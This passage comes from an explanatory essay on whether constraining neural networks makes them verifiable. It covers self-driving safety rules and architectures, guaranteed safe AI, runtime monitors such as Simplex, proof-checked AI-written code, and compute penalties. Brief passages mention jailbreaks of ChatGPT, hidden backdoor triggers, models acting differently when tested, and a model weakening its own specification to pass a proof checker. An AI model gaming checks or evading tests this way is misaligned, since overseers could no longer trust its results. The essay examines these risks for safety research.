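Later theory on learning multi-step calculations, outside the context of driving, finds smaller differences. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that when the training examples show every step, the number of examples needed doesn't grow with the number of steps. When they show only the final answer, the number of examples needed grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, and in some cases it grows that fast. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs an opposite case,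 in which the first step takes many examples to learn but end-to-end learning needs none because the final answer is always the same.

### A safe distance from two speeds

An interface also gives engineers quantities they can state and prove rules about. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of such rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS is meant to guarantee that a car never causes an accident. No rule can guarantee that a car is never in one, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from hitting it.

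The simplest rule concerns one car following another. In the worst case it allows for, the car in front brakes hard, while the car behind speeds up until it responds and then brakes more gently. The smallest safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front, ρ is the response time, a is the most the car behind may accelerate during that time, b is the least it will then brake, and B is the most the car in front will brake.

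Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 m/s². During the response time, the car behind covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres and reaches 22 metres per second. It then needs 22²/8 = 60.5 metres to stop. The car in front stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. With a response time of 0.2 seconds, it would be about 31 metres.

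The proof that this rule prevents rear-end collisions proceeds by induction over time. A car sets off only when the distance is safe. If the distance later becomes unsafe, the car has to start braking within its response time and continue until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. The safe-distance formula ensures that it can't hit the car in front during this period, and the same argument applies the next time the distance becomes unsafe. When several cars are nearby, the software calculates an acceleration limit for each and obeys the lowest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes how the rule for driving along a lane was proved in the theorem prover KeYmaera X and how monitors were derived from the same formal model.

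The rule doesn't depend on how the planner works, so it can check a neural network's plan as easily as a hand-written program's. But it needs the distance and both speeds, which a network that turns pixels directly into steering commands doesn't output. Engineers would have to add a component that measures them, and the guarantee would hold only if those measurements were right, as with VIPER's Pong tree.

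The proof also depends on the value of B. If the car in front braked at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it would stop in 20 metres, and the safe distance would be 61.5 metres. A car following at 56.5 metres could hit it. If B were infinite, the car behind would have to treat every car in front as if it were standing still and keep 81.5 metres away, which would obstruct normal traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to choose these values.

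### What a fixed interface leaves out

A detector in a modular system typically reports a box around each object and a label such as "pedestrian". If a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb while looking at a phone, the box and label don't show this, so the planner can't take it into account. Engineers could add gaze direction to the interface, but they would have to think of it first. *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Waymo, similarly warns that experts design interfaces for particular situations, and that these interfaces may struggle in new ones.

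Errors can also build up from one part to the next. If the detector places a car half a metre too far to the left, the predictor may wrongly predict a lane change, and the planner may brake unnecessarily. Training the detector alone penalises all half-metre errors equally, whereas training the whole system on its driving penalises the ones that lead to bad driving.

Some driving decisions are hard to write down as rules, such as how long to wait behind a cyclist before crossing into the oncoming lane. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, as saying that Tesla had used explicit modules because they were "so much easier to debug", but had found human values very difficult to codify.

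### UniAD and the trouble with recorded drives

Hu and colleagues tested variants of UniAD on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded 20-second drives. UniAD plans a few seconds ahead, and they measured how far the planned path was from the human driver's path and how often the planned path would have hit something.

| Design | Average distance from human's path | Plans with a collision |
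|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 1.13 m | 0.77% |
| Shared network with separate outputs | 1.15 m | 0.94% |
| Tracking, mapping and motion prediction, then planning | 1.01 m | 0.72% |
| Full UniAD, which also predicts occupied road | 1.00 m | 0.43% |

The full UniAD, which was trained as a whole but had to produce objects, lanes and predictions along the way, had the fewest collisions. These results favour both joint training and intermediate outputs that people can read. *UniTeD* (2026), which compares separate and unified perception and planning on a different benchmark, reports a gain of 2.8 points from unifying them. However, *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) reports that a simpler system, which avoids UniAD's compute-heavy modules and hand-labelled 3D objects, had collisions in 0.43% of plans at three seconds, compared with 0.71%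 for UniAD. The simpler system also ran 3.4 times as fast.

None of these nuScenes results shows how well a system drives. The tests are open-loop, meaning the car in the recording follows the human's path whatever the system plans, so a bad decision never leads to a worse situation. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) notes that UniAD had been tested only in this way. Hwang and colleagues give a comparison that uses a different averaging method. In it, UniAD's plans were on average 0.66 metres from the human's path, while those of Ego-MLP, a small network that receives the car's own motion but no pictures, were 0.35 metres away. A system that ignores its surroundings can score well because most of the recordings show cars going straight. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) describes this imbalance and finds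 open-loop tests especially doubtful for corners, where a driver has to keep adjusting.

That paper also criticises the last step in UniAD, ordinary optimisation code that pushes the planned path away from occupied road. The code does not use the map. If it accounted for everything relevant, the paper argues, it would closely resemble a traditional planner and defeat the purpose of an end-to-end system.

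### EMMA and the effect of more data

EMMA is closer to a pure end-to-end system. It is a version of Google's Gemini model that takes camera images, the car's recent path and a command such as "turn left", and outputs the coordinates of the future path as text. Hwang's group compared it with MotionLM and Wayformer, two planners that receive their input through a fixed interface. The planners received bounding boxes from powerful perception models that used lidar (laser ranging) and had access to later moments in the recording, which are unavailable to a car while it is driving.

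At a five-second horizon, EMMA's error was 0.68 metres, against 0.70 for MotionLM and 0.63 for Wayformer. After training on Waymo's 24 million internal driving scenarios, EMMA's error fell to 0.61 metres, and to 0.54 when it also wrote out an explanation. So an end-to-end system can beat a planner that has unusually good information about objects. But EMMA also had Gemini's general training and, in its best versions, more driving data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the interface.

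EMMA's explanation describes the scene, lists important objects with their positions and states a decision, such as keeping a low speed. The listed objects may not be the reasons for the path, even though the explanation looks like a readable interface. EMMA did about equally well when it generated the path before the explanation, and a path generated first can't depend on the explanation. Most of the benefit of adding explanations therefore probably comes from training on both.

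EMMA was still improving when Hwang's group had used all 203,000 hours of their planning data. Planners that weren't end-to-end also improved with scale in another Waymo study, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 84 planners on up to 447,000 hours of human driving, giving them only boxes, lane lines and traffic-light states as input. The planners improved steadily as the researchers increased model size, data and computation together. They also improved in closed-loop simulation, in which the planner's actions affect what happens next. The researchers counted a simulation as a failure if the car caused a collision or got much further or less far than the human driver had.

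The gains did begin to level off. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the interface may be partly responsible because it loses information, but they also mention limited data and leave the question open. End-to-end systems may have a limit too. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that more data steadily brought the planned paths closer to the human ones, but did not keep improving the driving in closed-loop tests. According to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), Zheng and colleagues found that adding rare situations helped more than adding random ones.

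### What the companies run

*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes Waymo's mixed design. Developers can train the large model as a whole, and its parts exchange learned lists of numbers, but it also produces explicit objects and road maps. Waymo uses these to check the car's plans and to run simulations with less computation. A simulator for a planner that works with objects only has to generate positions and speeds. A simulator for EMMA has to generate realistic camera images, and Hwang et al. list this requirement among the obstacles to using EMMA in real cars.

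Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that the company replaced many specialised modules with fewer, larger models because the old arrangement became impossible to maintain. Waymo has kept a separate validation layer in the car, which checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and can overrule it. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software and so has a commercial interest in the comparison, warns of the risks of relying on a single end-to-end system, as he says competitors increasingly do.

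The validation layer gives a weaker assurance than the RSS proof. The layer itself uses AI, so engineers can't assume it applies a traffic law correctly in every scene. Waymo calls the layer independent, but according to the company's 2025 description, the driving model supplies some of the signals used for validation. If that model fails to detect a cyclist, the validation layer may miss the cyclist too.

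Tesla and Wayve have gone further towards a single network. According to Understanding AI, Tesla replaced its old code with an end-to-end design, and Wayve trains one model for the whole driving task. Wayve argues that such a model adapts more easily to new cities. Either company could still put a separate check around its network, so a car described as "end-to-end" may or may not have one.

Mobileye's and Nvidia's designs are harder to classify. In 2023, Hu and colleagues cited the same 2022 material from each company both as an example of separate models for each task and as an example of a shared network with several outputs. Both companies may have changed their systems since. Mobileye's researchers designed RSS to apply to any planner, so the company could move to a more end-to-end design and keep RSS, as long as some part of the system still measured distances and speeds.

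### What crash data can show

Waymo said in December 2025 that its cars had less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers. If that is right, Waymo's service as a whole is much safer than human driving where it operates. The figure doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the architecture. Waymo's cars also have lidar, radar and detailed maps, and the company chooses where and when they drive. A camera-only system on other roads might crash more often for any of these reasons.

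Human supervision makes comparisons harder still. Suppose a network makes 100 dangerous mistakes and a human driver corrects 98 of them, leaving two crashes. Another network drives the same distance without supervision and makes ten dangerous mistakes, all of which cause crashes. The first network has fewer crashes even though it makes ten times as many dangerous mistakes. Most Teslas that use the company's driving software have a human driver supervising, so their crash rate measures the driver and the software together.

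Measuring the rate of very rare crashes also takes a great deal of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at about one fatal accident per million hours and proposed that automated cars should be a thousand times safer. At their assumed average of 30 miles an hour, Waymo's 200 million miles come to about 6.7 million hours. Human drivers would have about seven fatal accidents in that time, so these miles are enough to show a large improvement on human driving. But a system a hundred times worse than the proposed target would still have about an even chance of having no fatal accidents. Waymo also changed its software many times during this driving, and strictly speaking each version's safety record should be counted separately.

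To compare architectures fairly, a company would have to run two designs on the same kind of car, with the same sensors and level of supervision, and assign them at random to trips on the same streets. Fatal crashes would be too rare to compare, but minor collisions and emergency braking might be common enough to show a difference.

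## Whether the argument from software carries over

Crash records can't yet show how much a driving system's architecture contributes to its safety. People who want developers to restrict neural networks therefore need other arguments, and the history of safety-critical software provides one:

1. Restricting code made important properties checkable at a bearable cost.
2. Restricting neural networks does the same.
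3. People can specify the properties that matter for learned systems.
4. The network is the right thing to restrict.

If all four premises hold, developers should restrict the networks they put into critical roles. The Airbus code supports premise 1, at least where engineers have a specification, a task that doesn't need the forbidden features, an analysis tool suited to the code and a customer who requires the result. Premises 2 to 4 concern networks, and any of them could be false even if premise 1 is true.

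### Writing within rules and searching within them

A programmer who follows Holzmann's rules starts with a purpose, such as finding the highest of 50 sensor readings, and writes a loop with a fixed bound where a recursive function would also have worked. The rules change the program's form but not its purpose. Training, by contrast, only reduces the error on its examples. It searches among all the weights that a restriction permits, and may well find an unforeseen use of the remaining freedom if that lowers the error.

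Programmers can get round rules too. If recursion is banned, they can keep a list of unfinished tasks in a fixed-size array and use it in place of the call stack. The program then has no recursion, and the array's fixed size keeps its memory use bounded, but the call graph shows much less about what the program does. Few programmers do this because they gain little from it. In training, any gain is enough to favor such a workaround, even if nobody has thought of it.

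How far training can get around an architectural restriction depends on what the restriction fixes. A layer built with the Cayley formula has norm 1 at every parameter setting, so training cannot change the norm. A concept bottleneck fixes only the route that information takes. It does not guarantee that the values in the bottleneck match the concepts they are named after, so those values can also carry other information, a problem known as concept leakage.

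Banning recursion makes several checks on a program easier, including those for stack use, termination and run-time errors. Most restrictions on networks help with only one check each. Requiring a network to be monotone guarantees monotonicity, for example, but its owner needs separate evidence that it is accurate. Training for stability comes closest to the software rule, because a network with fewer unstable neurons is easier to check for any property a verifier can handle. But the benefit is greatest near the training images, and the networks tested were small. Premise 2 therefore holds for properties that follow from a network's form and for small networks that a verifier can finish checking, but not yet for networks in general.

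### A definition of a pedestrian

The ACAS Xu networks had a nearly complete specification because engineers had computed a table of the desired outputs before training them. Most networks are trained because nobody could write such a table for the task.

To specify "recognise a pedestrian" for a network that reads camera images, someone would have to define, for every possible array of pixels, whether it shows a pedestrian. Anyone who could do that in a form a machine can evaluate would already have a perfect pedestrian detector. (It might run too slowly for a car, in which case a network could still serve as a fast copy.)

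One can also define a pedestrian as a person on foot, which describes the street rather than the picture. People would have to decide whether that includes someone in a wheelchair or pushing a bicycle, but they could probably agree on most cases. But the network receives only pixels, so a proof would also need a mathematical account of how a person in any clothes, light and weather turns into pixels, and of what the network should do when only one shoe is visible behind a parked van.

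Local robustness avoids these problems by relying on the label a person has given each picture. It also lets researchers compare their tools, which probably explains much of its popularity. But a network can be robust at every photograph in a test set and still fail to detect a pedestrian in a new one.

Requiring an unchanged label is wrong when ε is large. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.5. Changing each pixel by at most 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. A network that was robust at a picture of a pedestrian and at a picture of an empty road would have to give the grey picture both labels, which no network can do. A smaller ε removes the contradiction, but nobody can give the exact value at which an altered picture stops showing what it originally showed.

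"Do no harm" is harder still to specify. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that formal definitions of harm and causation would together yield a specification, but they concede that neither is easy to formalise in general. One difficulty is choosing what to compare an action with. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme she directs, Ammann gives the example of a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of dying without treatment, 4% with drug A and 1% with drug B. A system that prescribes drug A meets this limit, although most people would blame a doctor who prescribed drug A while knowing about drug B. Comparing with the best treatment instead would require the specification to include every available treatment and its risks.

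Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them, when no single one is adequate. That would help if the specifications were wrong in different ways. But if they all used doing nothing as the baseline, drug A would satisfy every one of them.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues think premise 3 can be met often enough to base an approach on it. They call this approach guaranteed safe AI. It uses a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces evidence that the system meets the specification in that model.

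Suppose a network controls the valve that fills a water tank. The world model might be that the open valve lets in at most 5 litres a second and takes 4 seconds to close. The specification is that the tank never holds more than 1,000 litres. The verifier then has to show that the network keeps the tank within this limit as long as the valve behaves as the world model describes.

The evidence can be a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification. Where neither is available, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an estimate of that limit that approaches the right value as the verifier uses more computation. They want the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, if feasible, to overestimate what could happen. "At most 5 litres" is such an overestimate, so the proof still holds if the valve lets in less.

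Dalrymple and colleagues want such guarantees mainly because tests can miss serious faults. OpenAI had ChatGPT tested for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could plant a hidden trigger in a model that testers could not find without breaking a cryptographic code. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison is encouraging about what better theory can do, but less so about specifying what an AI system should do, since the requirements for a bridge are fairly clear.

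Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go further and call provable safety the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. They would require a safety proof for each action a system recommends, even if nobody understands the system. Their proposal needs premise 3 but not premise 4, because the network can have any form as long as its actions come with valid proofs.

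Such a proof is often easy to check, even if it is very hard to find. For example, a checker only has to confirm three conditions for the function E that Zhu's group used for the cart and the pendulum. Ammann's programme aims to have AI find functions of this kind for systems as large as a power grid, and to have a small trusted program check them.

Tegmark also thinks people can sometimes get provably correct code from a trained network. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he describes an automated method that extracted Python code from a network trained to add numbers. His group then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training set. He calls this a toy example. The proof also depended on people agreeing in advance what addition is.

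### What the critics dispute

Critics accept that a proof is valuable where engineers have good equations, but they object that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of rules that a prover can use. Even with the rules, someone would have to measure the state of the world accurately enough to apply them. A proof about a world model also guarantees nothing about whatever the model omits.

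Sceptics draw their best examples from biology. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another talk, estimates that one kind of proposal would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Researchers don't know what much of our RNA does, and predicting its effects would also require quantum chemistry. The talk broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but denies that this can replace work on the safety of general AI systems.

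Defenders of guaranteed safety grant many of the practical points, but they answer that AI is getting much better at mathematics and that future attackers will be more capable too, so the past record of formal methods may be a poor guide. They can also point out that a world model doesn't have to be exact if it errs on the side of caution. For example, Zhu's group proved that a car would stay on the road for any curve up to a limit, without knowing which curves lay ahead.

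A cautious world model can rule out safe actions, just as Astrée raised false alarms about safe code. Suppose a laboratory wants to prove that a machine that makes DNA never makes anything dangerous. If nobody can predict what an unfamiliar sequence will do, the model has to treat all unfamiliar sequences as dangerous, so the machine can make only sequences from an approved list. A programmer could prove that it makes only listed sequences without knowing any biology, but a researcher looking for a new vaccine couldn't use it to make unfamiliar sequences.

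Both sides could therefore agree about the tank and the approved list. They disagree about how many important problems fall between these two cases, where a cautious model rules out too much and nobody can write an accurate one.

AI may eventually write the models as well. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a model of their surroundings in a form that tools can analyse, and correct it as they go. In *Algebraic World Model* (2026), language-model agents build models of 25 public games, with proofs verified by the proof checker Lean. These games are programs with exact rules, so a model can in principle match them perfectly. An agent modelling a street or a cell would still have to estimate how wrong its model might be.

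### What Safeguarded AI had delivered by late 2026

Ammann's programme, Safeguarded AI, is part of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and has £59 million in funding. It started in mid-2024 under Dalrymple. The original plan was to run AI in critical settings under mathematical guarantees. The aim was to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks for such guarantees.

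ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, which were meant to produce one dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications, networks and proofs. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine more teams began work on applications.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme, for which it had set aside £18 million. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had come to expect general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. ARIA later dropped a second round of applications in physical systems because AI had advanced faster than the agency had projected. The plan had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which would have made a safeguarded service an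 attractive alternative. ARIA now considers that assumption false. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

Funding has gone into a larger set of tools and into cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* announces £22 million for eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove properties of software and hardware in real use. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

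At least seven of the theory projects had closed by autumn 2026, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*, while others continued. The start-up HASH had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and begun working with industrial partners. This work lays foundations for guarantees, but ARIA's account of the programme mentions no AI system in use with such a guarantee. The programme ends in 2027.

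ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI and hopes to return to physical systems when the tools mature, so the change doesn't show that the critics were right. But the programme did move towards the problems with the easiest world models. A programming language is easier to model than a supply chain because its rules are exact.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Premise 4 is false wherever developers can get the guarantee they want by restricting something other than the network. Control engineers have had a way to do this since the 1990s, when Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture. A complex controller normally runs the system, but a switch monitors the system and transfers control to a simple, verified controller before it is too late to recover. The wider practice of guarding a system this way during operation is called runtime assurance, and the monitor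 that Zhu's group built is an example.

In the water tank, the simple controller closes the valve. If the valve closes steadily over 4 seconds, at most 10 more litres flow in. The simple controller can therefore keep the tank from overflowing if it takes over at 990 litres or less. Suppose the switch checks the level once a second. Up to 5 litres can flow in between checks, so the switch has to act at the first check that shows more than 985 litres. The level was at most 985 at the previous check, so it is now at most 990 and will end at 1,000 or less.

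The proof never mentions the network, which could open and close the valve at random without causing an overflow. But it needs quite a lot from everything else:

- Engineers must identify a set of states from which the simple controller keeps the system safe indefinitely. Here these are the levels up to 990 litres, and the tank has to start among them.
- They need a limit on how far the system can move between checks, whatever the complex controller does.
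- The measurements must be accurate, or the switch must allow for their error. If the gauge can be wrong by 3 litres, the switch has to act above 982.
- The switch and the simple controller must keep working when the complex controller crashes, which usually means giving them their own memory and processing time.

If the real valve lets in 8 litres a second, the proof no longer applies, however well engineers have verified the software. A cautious switch also wastes some of the system's abilities, because the network can never control the tank above 985 litres. If the network keeps raising the level, the simple controller will be in charge much of the time.

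A tank can be made safe at any time by closing the valve, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its simple controller has to be able to fly it. Perception is a deeper problem. If a network fails to detect a pedestrian, the switch needs another way to detect her. If the switch relies on the same network, it will miss her too, and the guarantee fails. A second sensor such as radar may help, but then engineers need evidence that the two rarely fail together.

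Simplex also works for some rules about language-model agents. For the agent that needs a manager's approval for refunds above 500 euros, the company can build the check into its payment software, which then refuses larger refunds without approval, whatever the agent writes or has in its notes. A programmer can prove that the check works. No comparable check could stop the agent from misleading a customer, because nobody has an exact definition of misleading.

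### Programs and theorems that come with proofs

When an AI system writes a program or a piece of mathematics, people can also refuse to accept it without a proof. In proof assistants such as Lean and Coq, a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the stated assumptions and the steps before it. The check is the same whether a professor or an unreliable language model wrote the proof.

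Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the kernel never has to decide whether an arbitrary program is correct. It rejects any program without a valid proof, even a correct one, much as Holzmann's rule rejects a loop whose bound the tool can't prove. So the software precedent carries over fairly directly to programs that networks write, even where it fails for the networks themselves.

The old objection to verifying software was the amount of work it took. According to Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), verifying the 9,300 lines of the seL4 operating-system kernel took about 27 person-years, or roughly one for every 340 lines. But in a US military research programme that ended in 2017, expert attackers failed to break verified flight-control software, including software for a helicopter that carries people.

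AI has made proofs much easier to produce. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, on which off-the-shelf models wrote programs with valid proofs for 82% of the tasks in one verification language, 44% in a second and 27% in a third. The choice of language evidently matters a great deal, as it did for C. A failed attempt wastes computing time but does no other harm, since the checker rejects it.

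*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes a larger run in which one language-model agent wrote a first proof for each statement. If Coq rejected it, another agent received the error message and tried again, up to a limit. In about 380 hours, with no person involved after the start, the agents proved all 4,257 statements in four core modules of Iris, a library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time. However, Iris is public, so the models may have been trained on human proofs of many of these statements. People had also already worked out what to prove.

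That last step is now attracting investment. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and several start-ups are trying to verify software with Lean. Clark Barrett, who worked on Reluplex and on the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, is a founder of one of the start-ups, &Truth. Metz points out that someone must first write the specification, and that a verified application may behave in ways its designers didn't anticipate.

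### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the kernel will accept a proof that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

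Real examples are harder to judge. Early in 2026, researchers used general-purpose AI to rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. This is a valuable theorem about software that almost every computer uses, but by itself it would also hold for a program that left files unchanged. It also doesn't cover what happens when an attacker supplies a damaged file that no compressor produced.

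A model that learns from a proof checker's verdicts can't succeed by handling only the test cases. Dalrymple gives this as a reason why a proof checker is harder to cheat than ordinary tests. But a model that also writes the specification can succeed by weakening it. It could also add an assumption that makes the result trivial to prove. Tools can list the assumptions behind a proof, and *Algebraic World Model* comes with scripts that do this for one of its game models, but a person has to decide whether the assumptions are true.

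The danger of a formal specification not matching what people intended is smaller in mathematics. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the flow of fluids. Mathematicians had agreed on the wording of that problem long before, and many of them can check whether a formal version matches it. A specification for a new browser component may have only three readers, all with little time to check it.

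Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, what people have to trust will increasingly be the specifications and assumptions. Her programme is funding tools that show people edge cases and counterexamples before they approve a specification. She also notes that anyone who relies on a proof needs a reason to believe that it is about the system actually in use.

Proofs of this kind don't help with a network that processes camera images of a road. When the network classifies the road as empty, it can't supply a proof that the classification is correct, because nobody has written the definition of a pedestrian that the proof would need. Its developers can restrict its architecture and prove a narrower property, such as local robustness, but they have to rely on tests for recognition itself.

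## Whether competition rules out constrained models

Competition may keep developers from adopting a restriction even where it would make a network easier to check. The argument starts from the claim that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods with built-in structure. If restrictions for analyzability are structure of this kind, and they take away much of a leading model's ability, a developer who accepts them will lose customers and investors to one who doesn't. Restricted networks will then be used only in niches such as collision avoidance.

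### Chess, Go, speech and vision

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) bases the claim about general methods on the history of AI. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, observes that researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed. It nearly is over a single project, so building human knowledge into a program helps. Over a longer period, computation gets far cheaper, and methods that can use the additional computation overtake those that rely on built-in knowledge. He names two such methods, search and learning.

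The chess program that beat world champion Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer-chess researchers had tried to build in human understanding of the game. Go programs succeeded the same way 20 years later, using search and also learning by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Deep networks have also replaced vision programs written to look for edges and simple solid shapes.

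Sutton chose these cases himself, but others have found similar patterns. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study of 20 years of papers from CVPR, a computer-vision conference, which found strong adherence to his principles. It also cites a comparison in reinforcement learning, where general methods for stabilising training beat improvements designed for that field. These stabilising methods often limit a network's weights or internal values, so a general method can also restrict the network.

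### Scaling laws and the size of the penalty

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI measured how a language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, depends on the compute used to train it. Over a very wide range, the loss roughly followed

L = A · C^(−α),

where C is the training compute, A is a constant and α was about 0.05. Ten times as much compute therefore cut the loss by about 11%, for small and large models alike. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page by a research institute that tracks the industry, calls the story of AI progress "dominated by scale". It estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

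A restriction might multiply the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor k that is the same at every scale. Or it might lower the scaling exponent α, in which case k would grow with scale. Suppose two networks start out equal, with α = 0.05 for the unrestricted one and 0.04 for the restricted one. When the unrestricted network gets 10,000 times more compute, the restricted one needs 100,000 times more to keep up, so k is 10. When the unrestricted network gets 100 million times more, k is 100. In Sutton's examples, systems with hand-built knowledge fell further behind in this way.

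The few measurements on restricted networks are more encouraging. The penalty for Guide Labs' concept layer did not grow with scale, and widening LipNeXt kept raising its certified accuracy. Neither result comes from a model near the frontier, and nobody knows how the penalty for weight-sparse transformers changes at larger scales.

### Restrictions that contain no human knowledge

Convolution is a severe restriction that helped. A layer that turns a 32-by-32 grey picture into a grid of the same size has 1,024 × 1,024 weights, or about a million, if every pixel connects to every point on the grid. A convolution that computes each point from a three-by-three patch of pixels, with the same weights everywhere, has nine. The network loses little from this restriction because a cat looks much the same anywhere in the picture.

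Sutton says that modern vision networks build in only convolution and certain invariances. But he also lists symmetries among the things researchers should stop building in, and convolution builds in a symmetry by treating every part of a picture alike. Later work partly supports his warning. In 2020, Google researchers trained transformers without convolution on some 300 million pictures, and these models matched or beat the best convolutional networks, which had done better when there was less data. So a restriction that helps when data are scarce may stop helping when there is more data.

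His main objection is to building in "how we think we think". Lipschitz bounds, stable neurons, sparse weights and frozen weights don't build in human ideas about what a cat is, but a list of named concepts does contain human ideas, as does the interface between two modules in a self-driving car. The move towards end-to-end driving fits the pattern he describes fairly well.

But the amount of human knowledge in a restriction is a poor guide to the size of its penalty. Guide Labs' concept layer contains a lot of human knowledge but has a small penalty, while weight-sparse transformers contain none and need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. Certified training also contains none, and it loses accuracy on photographs. Sutton's lesson therefore doesn't settle whether a particular restriction's penalty is acceptable, and researchers have to measure it.

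### Chips that favour dense arithmetic

Part of the penalty for constraining a model comes from the available hardware. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase to describe a research idea winning because it suits existing hardware and software, even though it is no better than its rivals. She argues that specialised chips make it increasingly costly to pursue ideas outside the mainstream. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this to generative AI, where chips optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which might be better in the long run.

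Weight-sparse transformers are already at a disadvantage because the H100 is about 16 times as fast at block multiplication as at other arithmetic. If a new chip eliminated that difference, a thousandfold penalty would fall to about sixtyfold and a hundredfold penalty to about sixfold, though Gao's group doesn't expect sparse models ever to catch up completely.

Chip makers have little reason to design for models that nobody sells, and nobody will sell such models while they run so slowly. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) suggests that researchers can write algorithms and software for sparse hardware before it is widely available, to help create a market for it. Graphics processors became important to AI less deliberately, because engineers had already built them for video games.

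### The penalty as a delay

A compute penalty can also be expressed as a wait. Suppose a restricted model needs k times as much training compute as an unrestricted model of equal ability, and frontier training compute grows g-fold a year. The restricted model can match today's best model once compute has grown k-fold, which takes

t = ln k / ln g years.

Epoch AI estimates fivefold growth, with a range of 4 to 6. Growth could fall well below that range. The leading companies have been taking a larger share of the world's AI chips each year, and Epoch AI points out that once these companies have most of the chips, their compute can grow only about as fast as total production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, so the last column uses that rate.

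| Compute penalty (k) | Delay at 5-fold growth | At 6-fold to 4-fold | At 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.4 months | 1.2–1.6 months | 2.4 months |
| 2 | 5.2 months | 4.6–6.0 months | 9.1 months |
| 10 | 1.4 years | 1.3–1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 100 | 2.9 years | 2.6–3.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 1,000 | 4.3 years | 3.9–5.0 years | 7.5 years |

Three years is long enough for a developer of language models to lose any lead, though it is a short time in aviation, where the industry has spent longer than that writing its first standard for neural networks. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity tasks. At fivefold growth a year, a penalty of 2.2 to 2.6 would erase that lead, and a penalty of 1.7 would erase a lead of four months.

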